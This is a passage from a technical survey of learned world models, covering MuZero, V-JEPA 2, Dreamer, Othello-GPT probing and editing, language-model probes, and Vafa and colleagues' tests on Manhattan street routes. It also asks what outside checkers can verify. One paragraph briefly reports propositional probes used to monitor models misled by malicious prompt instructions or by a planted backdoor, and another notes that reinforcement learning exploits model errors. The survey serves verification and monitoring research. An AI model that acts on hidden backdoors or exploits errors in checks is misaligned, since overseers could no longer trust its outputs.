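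During training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and applies $g$ five times, using the actions MuZero took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the actual one, the predicted value with later results, and the predicted move probabilities with those the search produced. No part of the loss compares $s^k$ with anything in the environment. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

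In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero, which searches using the game's actual rules. MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games was about 20 times that of human testers, a record at the time.

Value equivalence describes what such a model has to get right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it through the Bellman operator, which gives the value of a state as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

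$$(T^{\pi}_{P}V)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

A learned model $\hat{P}$ is value-equivalent to the real dynamics $P$ if $T^{\pi}_{\hat{P}}V = T^{\pi}_{P}V$ for every policy $\pi$ and value function $V$ in some chosen sets. The smaller these sets are, the more the model can get wrong.

Suppose the three-square corridor has a vase on square 2 that the walker may knock over in passing, and the only reward is for reaching square 3. A model that tracks whether the vase is broken gives the same values as one that doesn't, so both are value-equivalent to the real corridor. If MuZero learned the second model, nobody could use it to find out whether a plan breaks the vase, however well it predicted rewards.

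*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence error for the policy that generated the training data. The result does not cover other policies.

### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested other policies directly. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted sum of the rewards the model predicted with the real discounted sum.

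Even for MuZero's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons, and the errors grew steadily with each step. When He and colleagues ranked all action sequences of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the other two) by how likely MuZero was to choose them, they found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model is unlikely to find these policies because it cannot identify them as good.

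In a further experiment, they made the search treat all moves as equally promising at first, instead of favouring those to which MuZero's policy network gave higher probabilities. They also replaced the value network with rollouts in the model, to see what the model contributed. This free search worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Free search did far better in Cart Pole when it used the actual game dynamics instead of the learned model. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is most accurate.

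These are small, deterministic environments, and the results in Go are more favourable. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained agent up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and found that it played about as well when searching with the learned model as with the real rules. But the policy network guided that search too, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the model is for moves that MuZero would rarely consider. An outside checker will often ask about these moves, for example to find out what would happen if the agent did something dangerous.

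It is also unclear how much of a trained MuZero's play comes from its model. According to He and colleagues, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that in most domains a trained agent does about as well when it takes moves straight from the policy network, and that search helped mainly during training, by producing better data and targets. In He and colleagues' own experiments, agents that searched did substantially better than the policy network alone, although part of the advantage may come from the value network.

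In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero, trained the model to reconstruct frames, and examined the decoded latent states in two board games and three Atari games. The states were more accurate in the board games and became less accurate over longer simulations, but planning could still correct for many of the errors. However, the reconstruction loss changes what the model learns. In *On the role of planning*, a similar loss made MuZero's model more faithful to the environment. Decoded frames from a MuZero trained with this loss may therefore make a MuZero trained without it seem more accurate than it is.

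### Predicting encodings instead of frames

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also has no decoder, but it learns from observations instead of rewards. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had a predictor $P$ estimate the encodings of the hidden parts from the encoding of the rest:

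$$\big\| P(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \big\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with parts removed, $y$ is the full clip, $\Delta_y$ marks where the missing parts were, and $E$ is the encoder. Without a reconstruction loss, the model could reduce this error to zero by giving every clip the same encoding. To avoid this, Assran and colleagues compute the targets with a second encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights $\theta$.

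This first stage involves no actions. For the second, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the encoding of the next frame from earlier encodings, the robot arm's position and an action. It needs no reward, because a person specifies the task with a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph as $z_g$ and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to it:

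$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \big\| \hat{z}_T(a_1,\dots,a_T) - z_g \big\|$$

The robot carries out the start of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that the system succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, and was up to 30 times faster than Nvidia's Cosmos, a model that generates video. The settings were controlled, and people had to provide intermediate goals for the longer tasks.

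Two newer designs address this limited reach. TuttoTech describes H-JEPA, from October 2026, which stacks several such models. The upper ones predict further ahead, and their predictions become goals for the ones below. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the encoder, the dynamics and a policy together, and the planner uses the dynamics to compare actions that the policy suggests. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. If the findings on MuZero carry over, part of the gain may come from the policy keeping the search among familiar actions.

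Distance to a goal is a useful measure only if the encoding captures the differences that matter to people. If two scenes that differ in such a way have nearly the same encoding, the planner will treat them as equally good. This might happen with a gripper just above a cup and a gripper holding it. Model exploitation can occur here too, when the planner chooses actions whose predicted encoding is close to the goal but whose real outcome is not.

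### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sees models of this kind as a better route to human-like intelligence than language models. In a September 2026 lecture, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he called language models very limited and "not a viable path" to such intelligence. In an earlier talk, reported in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argued that language models are good with sequences of symbols and can pass exams, but would learn less about the world from everything written on the internet than a small child learns by looking around.

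He also argues that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A model that learns from video by predicting pixels has to account for all of this detail, whereas a JEPA can leave it out of the encoding and focus on things like the path of a moving object.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now leads AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to pursue this idea, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Tech Times adds that preprints from his circle in May 2026 showed that current models are brittle. The company has announced no product or timetable. According to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, co-founder Michael Rabbat told TechCrunch that the company was still doing research.

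LeCun's preference for video over text is separate from his preference for encodings over frames. Oh and Zhu both treat language models and other large predictive models as possible implicit world models, and Zhu gives a reason that bears on the choice between video and text. Text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to continue it is also trained to predict outcomes. This argument suggests that text can teach a network something about the world, but it doesn't show that text teaches enough.

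Dreamer 4 provides some evidence for LeCun's side. Hafner and colleagues trained two Minecraft agents to imitate people, one starting from their video-trained world model and the other from Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained on far more data. The agent built on the world model did better. But that model had been trained on Minecraft recordings, including many that weren't used to train the Gemma agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of video.

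Eric Xing, another developer of world models and the president of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, gives the most direct reply to the second claim. He agrees that text is not enough, since nobody learns to swim from theory. But PAN 2, which his institute released in November 2026, predicts changes in a latent state and then reconstructs the observation. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets people verify its predictions against what really happens. A JEPA's predictions stay in a latent space, so people cannot read them to make the same comparison.

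Dreamer's dependence on its reconstruction loss also suggests that predicting frames has some use, but Hafner and colleagues only removed that loss and did not replace it with a JEPA's loss. V-JEPA 2's speed and robot results show that planning can work without frames, so the dispute may mainly be about how much performance a developer would give up for predictions that people can inspect.

### Measuring fidelity

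The usual scores for predicted video compare it with recordings. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared error per pixel, and SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. FVD (Fréchet video distance) compares statistical features of a set of generated videos with those of real ones.

Such scores can test more than appearance if the model receives the recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only 100 of them. The model gained 85% of the PSNR improvement that comes from training with all the actions, and all of the SSIM improvement. When they provided actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model gained about three quarters of the PSNR improvement in two other regions that look very different, so it had learned something general about what the controls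 do. But these tests use only actions that people chose, and a policy in training will try others.

High visual quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for good control. MuZero shows that it isn't necessary, since its model produces no images. It isn't sufficient because a model can have a low pixel error and still miss details that matter for the task, as when V reproduced the bricks on a wall but lost the road tiles that earn points. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. Errors of dynamics are the kind that ruin a plan, and they can look perfectly realistic. Assran and colleagues similarly complain that researchers working on video models for robots often evaluate visual quality instead of planning, and that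 such models have had limited success in controlling robots.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each of several Minecraft models. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model, because Oasis would add large structures of its own after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 also made mistakes, sometimes changing the items in the player's inventory over time.

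This test is closer to what an agent needs, but the player was trying to build a wall, not to find errors in the model that would produce diamonds. Reinforcement learning searches for such errors even when no one intends it to. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) proposes using learned models to evaluate agents with few resources before deployment. The model would have to be accurate for the agent being tested, and MuZero's results suggest that accuracy for one policy is weak evidence of accuracy for another.

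### What an outsider can check

Suppose a robot is in the corridor with the vase, and a checker wants to know whether its plan will break the vase. If the robot uses Dreamer, the checker can decode the predicted states into images and look, but this may fail if the vase is so small in the frame that it hardly affects the reconstruction loss. If it uses MuZero, the predicted states may not represent the vase at all, because the vase has no effect on the reward. A JEPA's encoding probably contains the vase, since its training depends on what is visible rather than on reward, but the checker would have to train a probe or a decoder to read it out.

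| | Dreamer | MuZero | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be decoded | Frames, rewards and the end of an episode | Rewards, values and move probabilities | Nothing without an added decoder or probe |
| What can be tested | Predicted frames and rewards against real ones; prior against posterior | Predicted rewards and values against real ones | Predicted encodings against encodings of real frames; success in reaching a goal |
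| What stays opaque | Which details of the latent state the policy uses | Whatever does not affect reward | What the encoder leaves out, and what a given distance means physically |

The designs also differ in how easy it is to interpret a failed test. If Dreamer's model predicts an intact vase and the real one breaks, anyone can see the error. With a JEPA, the error is a distance between the predicted and real encodings, and nobody can tell from a distance of 0.3 alone whether the vase is broken or the light has changed. The same problem applies to a safety filter that uses only latent states.

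Dreamer's decoded images also have limits. The actor receives $h_t$ and $z_t$, not the decoded frame, and the decoder may fill in typical details that the latent state does not specify. A decoded image of an intact vase is therefore good evidence about the model's prediction, but it does not show that the actor used information about the vase.

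## Othello-GPT and the board inside a sequence model

A network that only continues sequences has no dynamics function to call, unlike Dreamer, MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC, so evidence of a world model has to come from its predictions or internal activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

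In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, leaving 60 squares to play on. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the player flips every disc trapped this way. One move can therefore change several squares, and a disc's colour depends on much of the game so far.

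Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one per playable square. Li and colleagues gave it no rules and no board, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4. They trained one copy on a dataset of about 140,000 championship games, with a fifth held back for testing, and another on a dataset of 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves.

In unseen games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time when it had trained on synthetic games, 5.17% when it had trained on championship games and 93.29% when it was untrained. The championship version trained on far fewer games and a different kind of play, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

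Memorised games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the rate of illegal moves was still only 0.02%. The test is still lenient, because a network can pass it while giving some probability to illegal moves, and because the test checks moves one at a time instead of comparing whole continuations.

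### Reading the board with probes

After each layer, the transformer has a vector of 512 numbers for every move so far. Li and colleagues took the vector at the latest move and trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes use weighted sums of the 512 numbers, and the nonlinear probes are small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe got wrong at its best layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would get about 47% wrong.

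| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about the moves, from which a probe can work out part of the board by itself. The nonlinear probe's error of 1.7% is impressive mainly because its error on the untrained network is 25.4%.

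In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another safeguard, the control task. The tester keeps the activations but replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones, for example by assigning a random colour to each of the 60 possible latest moves. If the probe learns these labels too, it is flexible enough to memorise them, and its success with the true labels is weaker evidence about the network.

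Recovering the colours of the discs is better evidence of a learned world model than recovering only which squares are occupied, because the colours depend on which discs have been flipped. A square outside the centre is occupied if its token appears in the list of moves, so occupancy is a linear function of the input. Under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, a linear probe that recovers only occupancy would therefore be no evidence of a learned world model.

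Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that robust probing experiments remain difficult to design. They propose starting from a causal model of how the training text was generated, then testing whether the network has learned that model's hidden variables. They tried this on a synthetic navigation task whose causal structure they knew exactly. Othello has a similar advantage because its rules determine the correct board for any list of moves, whereas the correct values of hidden variables are rarely available for ordinary text.

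### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board that the probes read, Li and colleagues edited the activations while it was running. They chose one square, say a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe read the square as black:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ is the edited board, $L$ measures how far apart they are, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in successive layers up to the last. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour.

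If the network uses the board, its predicted moves should be legal on the edited board. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have seen those boards in training, so it was not recalling moves played on them.

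They also used edits to find which squares influence a given prediction. In the synthetic copy, these were almost exactly the squares that make the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because that network learned from players who were trying to win.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, but Balogh and Jelasity's chess results show that it does not automatically apply to other games.

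### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of linear probes that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the poor results came from the choice of labels. Using the network trained on synthetic games, they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it was. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. With black and white as labels, the best linear result was 75.0%, and guessing the most common colour for each square at each move gave 61.8%.

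The two codings contain the same information if the turn number is available, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. The probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot combine ownership with whether the turn is odd or even to recover the disc's colour.

The new coding also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a square by adding a vector $v$, the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, to the activation at each layer:

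$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the gradient method's 0.12 on the same kind of test. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which left 0.02 errors. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reports near-perfect edits.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. The tester may have looked for it in the wrong form, and in a game with less obvious symmetry than Othello, the right form might be hard to think of.

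### A board computed from many local rules

An ordinary Othello program starts from the opening position and updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a full game, because that would take up to 60 updates in sequence and the network has only eight layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, tentatively suggests that the network instead combines many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board.

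For example, one neuron in the second layer follows the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent of the player who moves next. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player who moves next, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The network seems to make many such corrections, since the board that a probe reads from it changes back and forth between the early layers.

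The report found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons tied to a single move detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.99). Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of their move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the turn number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early on.

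The report's evidence does not rule out that the network learned a general algorithm in addition to the local rules. A commenter objected that any algorithm looks like a mass of local checks when it runs on a parallel machine. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, suggests what such a description might look like. It defines a family of rules by the number of "mine" discs to be flipped in a given direction before a "yours" disc.

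If the network applied one flipping procedure everywhere, testing it on part of the board would provide some evidence about the rest. With separate rules for separate lines, the rule for A4 could be right while the one for A5 is wrong. The report suggests that gaps in the rules might explain why the network still makes an illegal prediction about once in 10,000 moves, but leaves this for future work.

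### From one board to the next

Besides representing a state, such as the board, a world model needs rules for how states change. The closest evidence for such rules in Othello-GPT is a set of directions in its activations that mark which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues detected these flips with a linear probe, with an F1 score of up to 97%. When they subtracted the direction for one flipped disc, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the flip had not happened. Measured against those legal moves, its predictions had 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. So the network represents the change from one board to the next and uses that representation in its predictions, although this edit worked less well than directly editing the network's representation of the discs.

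The encoded board also lags behind the game. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate on squares that had just changed than on squares that had been in their current state for some time. Accuracy fell again for squares that had stayed the same for very long. A program that stores the board in a table would show neither effect.

The edits only partly answer the third verification question, whether behaviour comes from the model. They show that the network's predictions depend on the encoded board in roughly the way the rules require, but not that they depend on it alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board. This was true even when they checked only the squares that make those moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are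 playable, so a simpler method may be enough. Edits still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network probably has more than one way to predict legal moves. Editing activations at several layers may also make the network rely on the board more than it normally does.

Each edit also tests only the next move. To test whether the network applies the rules for how a move changes the board, a tester could edit the board, add a move to the list, and check whether the network's next board follows from the edited one. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the edit doesn't change the earlier moves in the list, and the network works out each new board largely from that list. As another comment on the heuristics report explains, a transformer cannot use the finished board from one turn when it starts on the next, because the finished board exists only in a late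 layer. In Othello-GPT, the board is only an intermediate result in predicting a move from the earlier moves.

### Space in a language model

Othello-GPT was trained on one small world with known rules. Evidence from language models is harder to interpret, and much of it concerns facts that do not change. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), for instance, used linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 language models to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the models' activations at the place names.

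Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied descriptions of scenes instead. They gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 short prompts such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. They then asked whether the directions for these relations form a space in which "above" is opposite to "below" and "above and right" is the sum of its two parts.

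The result depends heavily on how it is measured. When the activations were projected onto a few principal components, the directions along which they vary most, the angle between the sum of "above" and "right" and the combined relation was about 7 degrees. In the full activation space, it was 67 degrees. The network does contain an arrangement like physical space, but this accounts for only part of how it represents these phrases.

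They also added a direction to the activation at the end of the prompt and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the answer they had steered towards in 74.3% of 600 trials. Steering towards "above", "below" and "left" always worked, while "right" worked in 79% of trials, "in front" in 62% and "behind" in 5%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this does not obviously explain the failure of "behind", which is a single word.

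Even the successes are weaker evidence than the Othello edits. Adding a direction for "above" could make the word "above" more likely without changing anything that represents the object's position. In Othello, flipping a disc changes which other squares are legal to play, so researchers can check whether the edit changes the model's predicted moves accordingly. A comparable test would put the cup above the table and the table above the rug, then ask where the cup is relative to the rug. Tehenan and colleagues state that they do not address movement, so their results concern states and not the rules for moving between them.

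### Propositions that the output contradicts

Describing a situation takes more than a list of relations or concepts. If a text mentions Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, a monitor must also identify who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built a probe that recovers whole statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

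The method relies on an earlier finding that an activation is approximately the sum of a vector for the word's content and a vector for what it belongs with. For person number $k$ and that person's attribute,

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent "Alice" and "Laos", and the $b$ terms link the two. Linear probes pick out the names, countries, foods and occupations, but matching them up requires knowing which linking vectors go together. Feng and colleagues first erased the link by moving the linking vectors for both people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a person's activation and one to an attribute's, would restore the right answer. These changes define a similarity measure, and the probe assigns each attribute to the most similar name.

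Using a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, they trained the probe on sentences generated from templates and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations of them. The overlap between the recovered statements and the true ones was within 10% of the overlap they got by asking the model directly.

Feng and colleagues' more interesting tests are those in which the model answers wrongly because of malicious instructions in the prompt, a backdoor planted by further training, or questions that provoke gender bias. In all three, the recovered statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. This is useful for monitoring, and it bears on the third verification question. In contrast to the Othello results, it shows that an accurate state can be present, and even guide answers in ordinary cases, while the model's behaviour departs from it.

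The test world is small and static, with two people, three facts about each and fixed lists of possible values. Feng and colleagues mention state changes as a subject for later work, so the probe shows which state the model has extracted from a text but not how it would update that state.

### Concepts the model is ready to report

All these probes require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that covers every token in the model's vocabulary. They measure how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes at that point or later, and average the effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

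$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, in this context or another. Each word has its own direction, which researchers can use for edits.

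Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model wrote it, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made the model write "Rugby" instead. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials.

They acknowledge that some such effect follows from how they built the directions, so they also ran a comparison. They split the model's usual representation of a concept into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. Using the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, though it contained only 6–7% of the variance, compared with 5% of trials for the remainder at the same strength. What the model can report therefore depends on a small share of its activity.

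One experiment comes closer to showing a process. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. Midway through the sentence, "nine" appeared on the list in one layer and "seven" in a later one, although neither number appeared in the output. The two numbers are successive steps of the calculation, but on their own they don't give a tester a rule to query or show how the model got from one to the other.

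The method can also miss information that the model is using. When a passage called for a past-tense verb, the model continued it correctly, but "past" appeared on the list only if the researchers had asked about the time of the events. Without that question, a monitor that relied on the list would have missed the tense, even though it affected the output.

### Keeping track of changes

Some experiments do test states that change. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes on two older language models, BART and T5, to read the final contents of each beaker in a written puzzle. Li and colleagues describe this information as at least weakly encoded.

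*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a more negative result for a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The prompts describe seven boxes with up to three objects each, then operations that change the contents. Probes at the final token did not find a consistent record of all the boxes' contents in any layer.

It also warns that a common way of scoring such probes can make them look better than they are. If every mentioned object is in one of seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about six times out of seven without reading anything from the network.

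Despite this result, the model may still be able to answer questions about the boxes. When asked about one box, it could look back for the operations that involved that box and combine them then, much as you can work out a walker's position in the corridor from the list of moves. But a checker could not reliably read the current state of all the boxes from a single activation and compare it with the state after the next operation.

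## Street maps and planetary orbits learned from sequences

The probes and edits used on Othello-GPT require access to the network's activations and a good guess about what to look for in them. The alternative is to ignore the activations and check whether the network's predictions, taken together, fit one consistent world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests of this kind for worlds that are finite automata and applied them to street directions, Othello and logic puzzles.

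By their definition, a model has recovered an automaton if, after every valid history, it gives positive probability to exactly the continuations the automaton allows. They prove that this is equivalent to giving positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every valid history. A perfect record on single moves would therefore show that the model has recovered the automaton, but a model with a nearly perfect record may still be far from recovering it.

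### A model that ignores the board

Their example is a simplified game, cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, which hold $n$ discs each, until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

Take a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold anything from 0 to $n$ discs, which makes $(n+1)^7$ states, and in $n^7$ of them no column is full. For $n = 1{,}000$ the share is

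$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In over 99% of states, every move the model could make is legal, even though the model contains no information about the discs. The 100-square corridor had the same problem.

Checking one move at a time fails here because different boards can allow the same moves for many turns. Vafa and colleagues show two boards with identical legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

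### Telling states apart by their futures

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows that in the smallest automaton for a given set of sequences, any two different states have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. A better test has to try continuations long enough to tell such states apart. In a corridor of 100 squares, for instance, 50 moves to the left are legal from square 51 but not from square 50. No shorter sequence separates the two squares, so a test limited to 49 moves cannot detect that a model treats them as the same.

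For two states $q_1$ and $q_2$, the Myhill-Nerode boundary $B$ is the set of minimal separating sequences: those that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last move. A model has a boundary of its own, $\hat B$, between two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. To find it, the tester needs a rule for which continuations the model accepts. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. If $s_1$ leads to $q_1$ and $s_2$ leads to $q_2$, the two basic scores are as follows (the bars count the sequences in a set):

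$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{x \in B : \text{the model accepts } x \text{ after } s_1 \text{ but not after } s_2\}|}{|B|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{x \in \hat B : x \text{ is legal from } q_1 \text{ but not from } q_2\}|}{|\hat B|}$$

The distinction test compares two histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of true separating sequences that also separate the histories for the model, and precision is the share of the model's separating sequences that are correct. The Connect-4 model has a recall of 0 because it treats all histories alike.

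The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state, such as R and RRL in the three-square corridor. The same continuations are valid after both, so any continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other is an error. The model's full boundary is too large to compute, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check every move in them after the other. If the model rejects any move, the pair scores 0.

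This rule is strict. If the continuations averaged 30 moves, each pair would involve about 900 checks, and a model that randomly failed one check in a thousand would fail about 59% of pairs. A low compression score therefore shows that the model sometimes treats equivalent histories differently, but not that it does so often.

### Three models of Manhattan

For their main study, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, with each street labelled with one of eight compass directions. Every training sequence lists an origin, a destination and then the turns between them. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

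They trained transformers on three sets of artificial routes. The first contains shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. The second contains noisy shortest paths, for which they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks, which take any legal turn at each intersection and whose destination is wherever the walk stops.

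| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal top prediction | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well on the usual measures. Their top predictions are legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe identifies the current intersection from their activations 91% to 99% of the time. On unseen trips, the shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, yet it passed only a tenth of the compression tests. The random-walk model passed half of them. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next single move, the random-walk model's compression score was 100%, so its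 inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

More data alone does not explain the random-walk model's advantage. The noisy shortest-path model was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and used the same large network as the random-walk model, but its compression score was the lowest of the three. Random walks are more varied, since they contain every legal turn, including turns that sensible drivers would avoid.

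Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery requires a model to give positive probability to every legal turn. But a model trained on shortest paths predicts its training data correctly when it gives almost no probability to a wasteful turn. Part of its low distinction recall may therefore reflect the efficient routes in its training data rather than an error about where the streets are.

### Moving the threshold

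The 1% threshold is a choice, and the scores depend on it. For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues report these results from a smaller sample:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

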